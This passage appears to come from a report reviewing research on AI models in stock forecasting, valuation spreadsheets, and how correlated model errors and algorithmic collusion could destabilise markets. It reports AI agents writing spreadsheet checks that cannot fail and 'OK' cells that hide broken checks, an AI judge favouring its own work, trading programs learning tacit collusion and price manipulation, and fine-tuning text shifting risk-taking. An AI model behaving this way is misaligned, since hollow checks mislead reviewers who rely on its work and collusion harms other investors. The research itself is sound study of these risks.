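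### Forecasts from past returns

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o forecasts stock returns from numerical data alone. Each prompt listed the returns of ten unnamed stocks over the past 12 weeks, and the model had to rank them by their likely return in the next week. The stocks came from 1,283 contests on Forcerank, a website where people had made the same forecasts.

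In these data, returns tended to reverse from week to week, so a stock that had just risen was slightly more likely to lag. GPT-4o instead ranked recent winners highest, and the stocks it ranked higher went on to earn lower returns. People on Forcerank also expected recent winners to keep winning, but they gave the latest week only about three times as much weight as the week before, while GPT-4o gave it more than ten times as much.

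Extrapolation, or expecting a trend to continue, is not always a mistake, because recent winners have often kept winning over periods of several months. To test whether GPT-4o was responding to patterns in the data or extrapolating regardless, the researchers generated artificial monthly market returns. In some series, good months tended to follow good months. In others, bad months tended to follow good ones, so a careful forecaster would have expected the latest move to at least partly reverse. The weight GPT-4o gave to the latest month hardly differed between the most persistent series (6.6) and the series that reversed most (5.9).

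GPT-4o extrapolated just as strongly on returns from after its training cutoff, so memory of past returns does not explain the extrapolation. A general instruction to avoid human biases had almost no effect. Even the most successful prompt, which summarised research on how investors extrapolate, reduced the weight on the latest month by only about 30%.

Other companies' models had the same bias. On questions about the direction of the whole market, GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.74 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fund that switched suppliers would therefore have kept much the same bias. These models are now old, but the newer agents in Wang's backtest also sold heavily during the 2020 crash and missed much of the rebound, which is consistent with extrapolation.

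In a second test, GPT-4o received up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and forecast the next month's return. Its 485 usable forecasts averaged 2.0% (about 27% a year, compounded). The past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38% (18% a year), and the stocks went on to earn an average of 1.12% (14% a year). The gap between forecasts and outcomes could be due to chance in this sample (p = 0.11), but Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) found a similar, statistically significant gap in an earlier version of the paper, which used 10,000 stock-months.

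GPT-4o also gave ranges that should have contained the next month's return 80% of the time. They contained it only 69.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for ranges taken directly from the past returns. Most of the misses were unexpectedly large gains, so an investor who used GPT-4o's ranges to sell shares short would have underestimated the possible loss. The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest, because in the larger 2024 sample GPT-4o's ranges contained 76.9% of outcomes, compared with 79.0% for the ranges taken from past returns. Both of GPT-4o's results are much better than those of company finance chiefs, whose 80% ranges for the stock market contained the outcome only 36% of the time in a survey that Chen and colleagues cite.

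### Irrelevant images and risky choices

A good forecast is useful only if the model acts on it. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether eight GPT models did so in an investment game. In each round, the model chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time. The model did not know whether the stock was good or bad, but this stayed the same for six rounds, and the model saw the stock's result after every choice.

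The game has a correct answer. If the stock has gained k times in n rounds, the probability that it is good is

P = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

The stock's expected payoff is 10 × P − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when P is above 0.8. One gain raises P from 0.5 to 0.75, so the bond is still better. A second raises P to 0.9, and the stock becomes better.

Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. Zheng told the model that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Volunteers had rated the 691 pictures from very negative to very positive, and Zheng sorted them into ten groups by rating. Each step up this scale raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points, which Zheng multiplies by ten to get an effect of 16.8 points. The difference in the raw data is somewhat smaller: the model chose the stock just under 40%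 of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52% of the time after the most positive.

The model's stated probability that the stock was good rose by only about 0.03 points per step and stayed close to the correct value. Part of this contrast may come from the order of the questions, because the model chose soon after seeing the picture but stated its probability only after seeing the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability right after showing the picture, positive pictures also had a small but statistically significant effect on it.

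The gap between the models' stated probabilities and their choices also existed without pictures, and telling the models to rely only on the stated probability did not close it. A risk manager who checks a model's forecasts may therefore miss errors in its trades. The newer GPT-5 models were less affected by the pictures.

Training text affects everyone who uses a model, unlike a picture in one user's chat. Zheng fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews. The version trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, and the version trained on negative reviews chose it 42% of the time. With invented financial news, the figures were 59% and 34%. A supplier could therefore change the risk-taking of all its customers with text unrelated to investing.

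### The Spanish regulator's study

An analyst can make mistakes in finding, interpreting or combining data. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, examined these steps in ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the systems scored the 35 companies in Spain's main share index on how likely each was to beat the market.

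The researchers prompted the system in three ways. The first was a simple request for a score. The second gave a formula with fixed weights for 12 measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio and recent price rises. In the third, a person reviewed each score from the second method and had the system correct its mistakes.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sort the mistakes into four classes:

- **Finding data:** a system used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, to assess the Spanish firm Amadeus IT.
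- **Interpreting data:** a system treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, although it may mean that the share is cheap.
- **Calculating:** a system reported a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56.
- **Checking and explaining:** a system admitted that its figure for a company's return on equity was wrong, then kept using it.

The explanations usually sounded convincing even when the numbers were wrong. The paper gives no error rates. Mistakes became less frequent as the suppliers updated their systems, but all four classes of error still occurred in January 2026.

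Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) found in *TradeTrap* that a small fault in one component of a trading agent can spread through the agent's later decisions and leave the whole portfolio with extreme positions and large losses.

To measure returns, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk bought the five highest-scoring stocks each month and shorted the five lowest-scoring ones. On average, this portfolio beat the index by 0.35% a month with the simple request, 2.24% with the formula and 3.04% with human corrections. They conclude that guided and supervised models can beat the market.

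Ten months of data is too little to support that conclusion. The table shows each system's average monthly lead over the index, followed in brackets by the t-statistic that its average and volatility imply. With ten observations, a t-statistic has to exceed about 2.26, rather than the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

| System | Simple request | Formula | Formula with human corrections |
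|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% (−0.5) | 1.5% (1.3) | 3.0% (1.9) |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% (0.4) | 2.4% (1.1) | 2.7% (1.8) |
| Gemini | 0.9% (0.6) | 2.8% (2.7) | 3.0% (2.8) |
| Perplexity | 0.5% (0.3) | 2.3% (2.2) | 3.5% (2.1) |

Only Gemini passes, although the paper describes all four supervised portfolios as significant. The paper reports somewhat higher t-statistics for most of the guided portfolios because it adjusts for links between one month and the next. Even with the paper's figures, ChatGPT and DeepSeek would fail the stricter threshold for ten observations. The four systems also don't provide four independent tests, since they all chose from the same 35 stocks in the same ten months.

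The paper also measures success in an unusual way, by subtracting the index's return from that of a long-short portfolio. Such a portfolio has little exposure to the market, so the subtraction makes the result depend on how the index performed. The paper does not adjust for factor exposures or mention trading costs.

The benefit of supervision is even less certain. Human corrections added 0.8 points a month to the average return, but the share of correct predictions across all 35 stocks fell from 57.9% to 57.1%. People could also keep making corrections after the first trading day of the month, so they may have known how prices had moved since then, while the systems were limited to earlier information. Even if the gain is real, some of it may reflect the supervisors' own skill.

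With official company filings, the average monthly lead rose from 0.4% to 1.0% for the simple request, but it fell from 2.2% to 1.7% for the formula and from 3.0% to 2.0% with human corrections. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also report that filings improved the recommendations, but the overall result is positive only without DeepSeek, which handled long documents badly. Leaving out a system after seeing its results is a mild form of choosing the best of many trials.

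The examples of faulty reasoning are more useful than the returns, because a single case can show that a kind of error happens.

### Valuation spreadsheets built by AI

Much of an analyst's work goes into spreadsheets that other people use to make decisions. A typical valuation spreadsheet forecasts a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow for several years, then converts the future cash into a value today. In the simplest case, where cash grows at a constant rate forever,

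value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return investors require for taking the risk. If a company will generate $6 million next year and that amount will grow by 2% a year, the company is worth $100 million at a discount rate of 8% and about $86 million at 9%. A small difference in judgement can therefore change the valuation a lot, even if every formula is correct.

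*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI agents with 55 people on this task. Each received three years of a company's accounts and had to produce a complete valuation spreadsheet and a short memo. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a serious fault, such as a balance sheet that does not balance, caps the score. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4. It took about 20 minutes per spreadsheet, while the people typically needed more than three hours.

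All 24 agents were better at building the spreadsheet than at choosing what to put in it. The best agent passed 93% of the checks on construction and 78% of those on judgement, and the median gap across agents was 26 percentage points. Among senior analysts, the gap was less than 4 points, so the judgement checks were not simply harder. The agents almost always defined free cash flow correctly, but they separated the spending a company needs to maintain its business from the spending that helps it grow in only 2% of cases. Making that distinction requires knowledge of the particular company.

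The agents' discount rates were also more often round numbers, with 40% being multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in professional spreadsheets. Rounding makes two investors who use agents more likely to arrive at the same rate, although it doesn't prove that agents agree about any given company. When two professionals valued the same company, their discount rates typically differed by 1.47 percentage points and their share values by 25%. Such differences give one investor a reason to buy what another wants to sell.

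Two benchmarks from April 2026 tested somewhat older AI models. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) had experts grade financial models that people and AI built for the same ten tasks. People averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the tasks and took about one hour per task, compared with 18 for people. But the graders judged that two of GPT-5.4's spreadsheets, six of Claude's and one of the human ones would take longer to repair than to rebuild.

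*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 100 tasks typical of a junior investment banker. Many of the tasks require a spreadsheet, slides and a report that agree with one another. The best model, GPT-5.4, met the standard for work that needs at most light editing on 16% of the tasks. Bankers who rated a selection of the AI-made files considered none of them ready to send.

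A different benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance* (2026), tested investment research and found that an agent's tools affected its performance as much as the underlying model did. In *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), the best model answered 46.8% of research questions correctly. Scores have risen since then, but the tasks have also become harder, so the figures do not measure progress directly.

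### Which errors a reviewer can see

The most recent of these benchmarks, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 agents on 101 spreadsheet tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced person about 33 hours. To pass, a spreadsheet had to answer every question correctly and meet nearly all of the criteria for clarity and reuse. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. When only the answers were counted, the top agent got everything right on 59% of the medium and harder tasks and 45% of the hardest.

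Among the spreadsheets with wrong answers, the researchers attributed the failures to five causes:

| Main cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
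| Faulty construction | 11% | Modelling 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

A reviewer will notice blank cells at once, but a doubled salary bill is harder to spot because the formulas work and the total may look reasonable. Misreadings and poor judgement caused 85% of failures in the stronger agents, which ran on Claude and GPT models, compared with 52% in the others. As models improve, obvious errors disappear first, and a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to see.

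Different agents can also make the same mistake. In one task, agents had to find how much cash a company had received from issuing shares. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents reported the total balance of share capital, 933.6 million. Some of the seven may have used the same language model with different software, but the test combined each model with at most four kinds of software, so at least two different models made this mistake.

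Many spreadsheets contained checks that could not fail. In one, the agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Dozens of others had a summary cell that could display "OK" while some of the checks were broken. One cell counted the checks marked "FAIL" but not those that had stopped working and showed an error code. On harder tasks, the agents also wrote long, nested formulas that are difficult to follow.

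The code behind a spreadsheet can hide errors too. In Krumdick and colleagues' test, the agents usually produced the first version with a single block of Python, hundreds of lines long, and the experts graded only the finished file. Code can run without warnings and still be wrong, as in the backtest that matched headlines to prices by date and so made a losing rule look profitable.

Experts in Krumdick and colleagues' study needed more than two and a half hours to grade each spreadsheet, longer than the agents took to build one. Another model could do this review, but models vary widely in how many errors they find. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), 20 models searched a spreadsheet for 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, but the weakest model found only two. Many models missed obviously odd numbers, and several overlooked formulas that left out fixed costs.

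AI reviewers may also be too generous. In Krumdick and colleagues' test, the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently gave AI-built spreadsheets higher marks than human experts did, even with detailed grading instructions. It also seemed to favour its own work. Lu and colleagues and Poeltl and colleagues both looked for such favouritism in newer judges and found no clear sign of it. Even without favouritism, a model that reviews a spreadsheet it built may misread an instruction the same way both times and so confirm its own error.

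## Theory: how shared models could move markets together

When some traders value a share too high and others too low, their errors largely cancel and the price ends up close to the right value. A market can therefore be efficient even when its traders are naive, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this argument assumes independent errors. Traders who run the same model may not make independent errors.

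### What a hundred forecasts are worth

Suppose N models each estimate a share's value. Each estimate's error is zero on average and has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. To find the variance of the average estimate, count s² once for each model and r × s² once for each ordered pair of different models, then divide the total by N²:

variance of the average = [N × s² + N × (N − 1) × r × s²] / N² = s² × [(1 − r)/N + r]

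Adding models shrinks the term (1 − r)/N towards zero but leaves the final r unchanged, so the variance never falls below r × s².

With 100 models, s = 10% and r = 0.3, the variance is 0.01 × (0.007 + 0.3) = 0.00307. The average is typically wrong by about 5.5%, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. The number of independent estimates that would do equally well is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

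which here is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. Another 900 models would raise it by less than 0.1.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average of 100 estimates | Effective number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 9.0% | 1.2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of AI agents that vote on an answer. The formula is exact when every pair of sources has the same correlation and approximate otherwise. It doesn't account for constant bias. If every model's forecasts are 1% too high, as GPT-4o's forecasts of monthly stock returns roughly were,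 their average is also 1% too high, however many models contribute.

### Where the correlation comes from

Investors can end up with correlated errors for several reasons, and switching to another model supplier removes only some of them.

| What investors share | How it leads to the same error | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The same parameters give similar answers to the same question | Different suppliers |
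| Training data | Competing suppliers train on much of the same text | Models trained on different data |
| News and prices | A false headline reaches everyone at once | Independent sources |
| Prompts and agent software | A standard instruction changes every customer's portfolio | Instructions written by each investor |
| Risk rules | The same threshold triggers sales on the same day | Different thresholds |

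In Wang's backtests, telling a model to hold more cash sharply reduced the share of its portfolio in stocks. If a software company added such an instruction to its standard prompt, its customers might all sell stocks, whichever model they had chosen.

Risk rules can make investors sell together even when they disagree about what shares are worth. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) assumes that crowding comes only from similar forecasting models, not from executing orders in the same way. That is reasonable in calm markets, where funds with different forecasts often trade different assets. But in a sharp fall, funds whose programs all sell immediately compete for the same few buyers.

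### From a shared error to a market fall

Similar orders move prices much more than independent ones. Suppose 1,000 funds each trade 0.01% of a share's daily volume, and the share typically moves 2% a day. A single order moves the price by 0.02%, according to the square-root formula in Wang's backtest. If each fund is equally likely to buy or sell, most orders cancel out and the remaining imbalance typically moves the price by about 0.1%. If all 1,000 make the same error and sell, they sell 10% of the daily volume and the price falls by 0.63%. If only ten funds did so, the price would fall by 0.06%, so the funds that share an error must control a large part of trading to do damage.

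Other investors can usually absorb a fall of 0.63% by buying. The danger is greater when the fall forces someone else to sell. This can happen to a fund that has borrowed, whereas a fund without debt can wait. For example, a fund might hold $400 million in shares, bought with $100 million of its own money and $300 million of debt, and its lender might allow it to hold at most four times its own money in shares. If share prices fall by 5%, its holdings drop to $380 million and its own money to $80 million. It may now hold only $320 million in shares, so it has to sell $60 million, three times its loss.

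These sales push prices down further, which forces more sales. Suppose such funds own 5% of the market, and selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by 2%. After the first fall of 5%, the funds sell 0.75% of the market, and prices fall by another 1.5%. Each round is 0.3 times as large as the one before. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives the general result:

total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

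Here k is the size of each round relative to the previous one. With k = 0.3, the total fall is 7.1%. If the funds owned 10% of the market, k would be 0.6 and the total fall 12.5%. At about 17%, k would reach 1, and in this simple model prices would never stop falling. The loop requires all three conditions: a large market share, borrowing or something else that makes investors sell after losses, and a market thin enough for their sales to move prices.

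In real markets, doubling the size of an order usually less than doubles its effect on the price, so each further sale adds less to the fall and the loop tends to fade. But buyers may withdraw as prices fall. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that people hesitate to buy when they cannot explain why AI traders are selling, especially if they might have to sell again before the price recovers. An exchange can halt trading to give buyers time, but AI traders might learn to sell just before an expected halt. Brunnermeier presents this as a scenario to prepare for and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh such risks.

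Speed makes the loop more dangerous because an investor who expects others to sell gains by selling first. Danielsson (2024) uses a game-theoretic model to conclude that common data, speed and this incentive to act alike make financial crises faster and more severe. These risks are not unique to AI. In October 1987, according to Kohli, investors managed $60–90 billion using formulas that sold shares as prices fell, and in August 2007 many quantitative funds with similar holdings sold at the same time.

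Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a feedback loop in which AI systems retrain on prices that their own trades have moved, so those prices can appear to confirm a shared error. The loop doesn't depend on debt. In their model, correlated errors without this feedback make prices more volatile but do not amplify extreme losses. They estimate that extreme losses become 18–54% larger when about 70% of institutions use AI, the correlation is 0.6 and the feedback strength is 0.28.

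That 70% estimate is fragile because Meng and Chen infer it from how similar institutions' portfolios have become, and portfolios can become more similar for reasons other than AI. The amplification in their model also increases when trades have less effect on prices, which is the opposite of what happens in the selling loop above. The paper calls the same quantity "market depth" in one place and the inverse of market depth in another, so this result is hard to interpret.

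### Putting a price on the common trade

Investors have little reason to avoid a crowded trade on their own. Each of the 1,000 funds above would estimate its price impact at 0.02%, although together they move the price by 0.63%. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, describe this as a game in which N investors receive the same signal and each chooses how much to buy. The amount each investor chooses alone, and the amount that would be best for all N together, are

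chosen alone = a / (h + L × (N + 1))

best together = a / (h + 2 × L × N)

Here a is the expected return before price impact, h is the cost of bearing risk, and L is the cost of price impact and forced sales. With ten investors, a = h = 1 and L = 0.1, each investor buys 0.476 units, though 0.333 would be best for the group. Their total position is therefore 43% too large, and with very many investors it approaches twice the best size. A fee equal to L × (own position) × (everyone else's total position) would correct this, and an investor whose trade nobody else shared would pay nothing.

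"Best" here means best for the ten investors only. Part of what they lose to price impact goes to the people they trade with, and if they buy less on a correct signal, the price reflects less of what they know. The case for a toll is strongest when the shared signal is wrong or when crowded positions are likely to end in forced sales.

Charging the toll would require knowing everyone's holdings. Benhamou and colleagues tested a substitute that uses only past prices. This penalty lowers the score of assets that contributed heavily to the strongest common pattern of returns over the previous two years. They added it to a rule that bought the three best recent performers out of ten exchange-traded funds. Between January 2012 and July 2026, the largest fall from a peak was 14.1% with the penalty and 23.6% without it, while the Sharpe ratio hardly changed.

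The 9.5-percentage-point improvement could be luck, since its 95% interval runs from −3.3 to +18.4. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength during development, and that strength has the smallest fall of the seven they report. A common pattern in returns may come from interest rates or economic news, so the test does not show that AI caused any crowding.

### Shared views and shared selling rules

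Kohli uses a larger simulation to find out which kind of sharing causes market-wide falls. AI agents manage the savings of several thousand clients in 20 stocks and cash. The agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models. Each agent's view of a stock combines a part specific to the client, a part from the client's model supplier and a part common to all suppliers. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves, and the agents trade immediately.

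Many agents also apply automatic selling rules, which they check every day. Half follow a volatility target. For a client who normally holds 60% in stocks, the target is 12% a year, so if the portfolio's measured volatility reaches 24%, the agent sells half the stocks. Three in ten agents halve a client's stock holdings when the portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak.

Kohli measures how far the agents' trades alone push the whole market down over five days. In the worst 1% of periods, the fall exceeded 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These thresholds were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients.

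The clients' views were highly correlated. For a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent views is

effective number = 1 / [(1 − p) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

where p is the client-specific share of each view (0.4), c is the share of the rest that all suppliers have in common (0.48), and H is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares (0.66). The result is 2.0. Even with a very large number of equal suppliers, it would rise only to 3.5, because of the part that all suppliers have in common.

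Yet shared views did not make the extreme market-wide fall larger. An agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it, so its views mostly move money between stocks. When Kohli let the agents act on their views more strongly, the extreme five-day move in a single stock rose from 3.90% to 4.85%, while the extreme market-wide fall stayed at about 1.9%. The automatic selling rules have a different effect because they make agents sell all their stocks at once.

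Kohli then tested remedies on the simulated market. Each test compared two runs with the same returns, clients and initial views, so only the remedy differed.

| Remedy | Change in the extreme market-wide fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Views that depend more on the client | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise added to every view | +12% (±4) |
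| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on AI trading on days of heavy AI trading | −35% (±4) |
| Different selling thresholds for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| Spread trades, trading cap and different thresholds together | −63% (±4) |

The best remedy depends on the selling rule. When every agent followed a volatility target, giving agents different thresholds reduced the fall by 65%, and slowing their trading reduced it by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, and the effect of different thresholds was indistinguishable from zero.

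To reduce crowding in single stocks, Kohli recommends a diversity of suppliers and more personal advice, but his results support this only weakly. Among agents with strong views, ten equal suppliers reduced the moves of single stocks relative to the market by 5%, and more personal views reduced them by 15%. The combination aimed at the selling rules reduced them more, by 24%, among agents with ordinary views.

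Supplier diversity helps more when only one supplier fails. In another test, Kohli made all of one supplier's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that supplier served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When all suppliers made the same error, the market fell by more than 1.2%, whether there was one dominant supplier or ten equal ones.

### How far to trust the two-thirds reduction

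The claim that the combined remedies remove 63% of the extreme fall rests on both measurements and assumptions. The simulation generates share prices from blocks of real daily returns for 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Each supplier's market share comes from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one supplier had 80.5%, and the value of c comes from an experiment by Ross and co-authors. Kohli set the agents to trade enough to replace their portfolios about once a year, close to the 75% a year that an older study found for households.

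The selling rules affect the result most, and their numbers are the least certain. Kohli cites research on volatility targets and loss-based selling, but no data on how many AI-advised clients have such rules. He assumes that agents manage 5% of the market and that all volatility targets use the same formula and the same estimate of volatility. The remedies work by breaking up this assumed uniformity, so they would help less if real advisers already use different thresholds.

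Kohli repeated the test under 14 other assumptions about factors such as price impact, trading volume and the number of clients, and the reduction stayed between 59% and 70%. One variation gave every client a selling rule, but none made the rules rarer or more varied from the start. The size of the fall is less stable than the percentage reduction, since the baseline fall was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another. The simulation also leaves out investors who anticipate the agents' sales and buy when prices are low.

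The separation between views and selling rules may not hold for language models. Wang's agents sold most of their stocks in the 2020 crash, although their software had no selling rule. They had formed a similar view of the whole market and moved into cash. In Kohli's terms, their shared view worked like a shared selling rule, and different selling thresholds would not have prevented the sales.

Kohli also replayed real crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the agents deepened the fall from peak to trough by 8.6 percentage points, which the combined remedies reduced to 2.5. In 2008, they pushed prices as much as 6 points lower during the decline, but the final low was no deeper because they had sold early and bought back before the market reached bottom. Automatic selling is therefore most harmful in a sudden crash.

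### Coordination without a mistake

AI traders can also act together when none of them has misjudged anything. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few speculators know an asset's true value. If they all trade heavily on this knowledge, the price quickly approaches the true value and little profit remains. They would earn more if they all traded less, as a cartel would, but each has a reason to trade more than the others.

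The speculators are programs that use Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. Each program keeps a table with the expected profit of every action in every situation. It usually picks the action with the highest expected profit, sometimes tries another, and updates the table after seeing the result. The programs cannot communicate and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than traders who compete with each other would.

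The programs reached high profits in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, an unusual price revealed that one of them had traded too much. The programs learned to respond with heavy trading that cut everyone's profits, and this threat deterred them all from trading too much. When there was a lot of random trading, heavy trades sometimes lost money through bad luck. The programs then stopped making such trades, so they never learned that heavy trades were profitable on average. Because all the programs became too cautious, they all earned more. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that profits were high at both low and high levels of random trading but not in between.

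Better forecasts would not prevent this collusion, because the speculators already know the true value. The collusion harms other investors by making the market less liquid and prices less informative. All the programs in the simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues describe as helpful for collusion but not necessary. Brunnermeier suggests making retaliation harder, for example by collecting orders and executing them together at random times.

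In a second paper by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the programs can plan ahead, and the market also contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise. When there was enough trend following, the programs learned to jointly push the price above its true value and then sell to the trend followers.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", since the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is mainly a dispute about blame, because prices become less informative whatever the behaviour is called. Whether the result applies to real markets matters more. Goldstein considers it credible because the programs have no information about whether they are in a simulation. But the simulated market is much simpler than a real one, and the researchers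 call their 2025 paper a proof of concept.

The result also may not apply to language models. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had Q-learning programs and language models decide when to withdraw money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning programs coordinated well, but the language models' beliefs differed, which weakened their coordination.

### When agreement improves prices

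Investors who agree may all be right. If a company loses its main customer and its shares are now worth $60 instead of $100, a thousand funds selling at once bring the price to $60 sooner, so fewer people overpay by buying at $90. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites evidence that machine learning makes share prices more informative, but also mentions the concern that similar strategies make markets fragile. Meng and Chen also accept that AI can improve prices when its users' errors are not too similar.

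The variance formula implies that the price can become less accurate even when every investor becomes more accurate, if their errors also become more correlated. Suppose 100 investors who work without AI each make a typical error of 20%, with a correlation of 0.05 between their errors. Their average is typically wrong by 4.9%. If they all switch to AI and halve their individual errors to 10%, but the correlation rises to 0.3, the average is typically wrong by 5.5%, so the price is slightly worse. If the correlation rises only to 0.2, the average error is 4.6% and the price improves. With many investors, halving the individual errors improves the price as long as the correlation less than quadruples.

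This calculation leaves out forced sales, which can push prices too low even when the shared forecast is right. The shares worth $60 might fall to $50 if funds with debt have to sell as the price falls. Later prices give some indication of the cause. The price should stay near its new level if the sales were based on correct information, but it should recover once the selling stops if they were forced or based on a shared mistake.

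## Measurements of how often models agree and err together

Whether AI makes prices more or less accurate depends partly on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Researchers have measured how similar real models' errors are, first on exam questions and later on forecasts and share recommendations. Some of the highest figures are high largely because of how the researchers calculated them.

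### The same wrong answer

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The study did not examine trading.

Good models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models guessing among them would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for guessing. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than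 they would have by guessing.

Two models from the same company shared more errors than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also shared more errors, especially on HELM. According to the study's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, and 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the figures are 40% and 45%.

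The study does not establish why better models share more errors. Their developers may train them on much of the same text, so that they learn the same misconceptions. Another possible explanation is that better models get the easy questions right and err mostly on hard ones where one wrong answer is especially plausible, so two models might choose it even if they were trained on different text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for some wrong answers being more plausible than others. Two funds that make the same mistake lose money together under either explanation, but training models on different data would reduce shared errors only under the first.

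Shared errors also make it less reliable to have one model check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the rest. This overrated models weaker than the grading model, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

The pattern persists in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

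### Errors in forecasts

Forecasting is closer to investing than taking an exam is, but shared errors are harder to measure in forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between the errors of each pair of models was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act as a single forecaster with some noise.

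That conclusion is too strong, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half of the questions end in yes, and two forecasters answer with independent random numbers that average 50% and typically vary by 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error and the random number contributes 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

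These two forecasters share no knowledge or method, yet their errors are more correlated than those of the three models. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

### Nine months of calls on 24 stocks

The most direct evidence on trading, *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), has a similar problem. Zhang collected daily calls separately from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from 17 February to 24 November 2026. A Buy was correct if the stock rose over the next 20 trading days, and a Sell if it fell. Zhang labels a date "after a fall" if the Nasdaq 100 had fallen over the previous 20 trading days, and "calm" otherwise.

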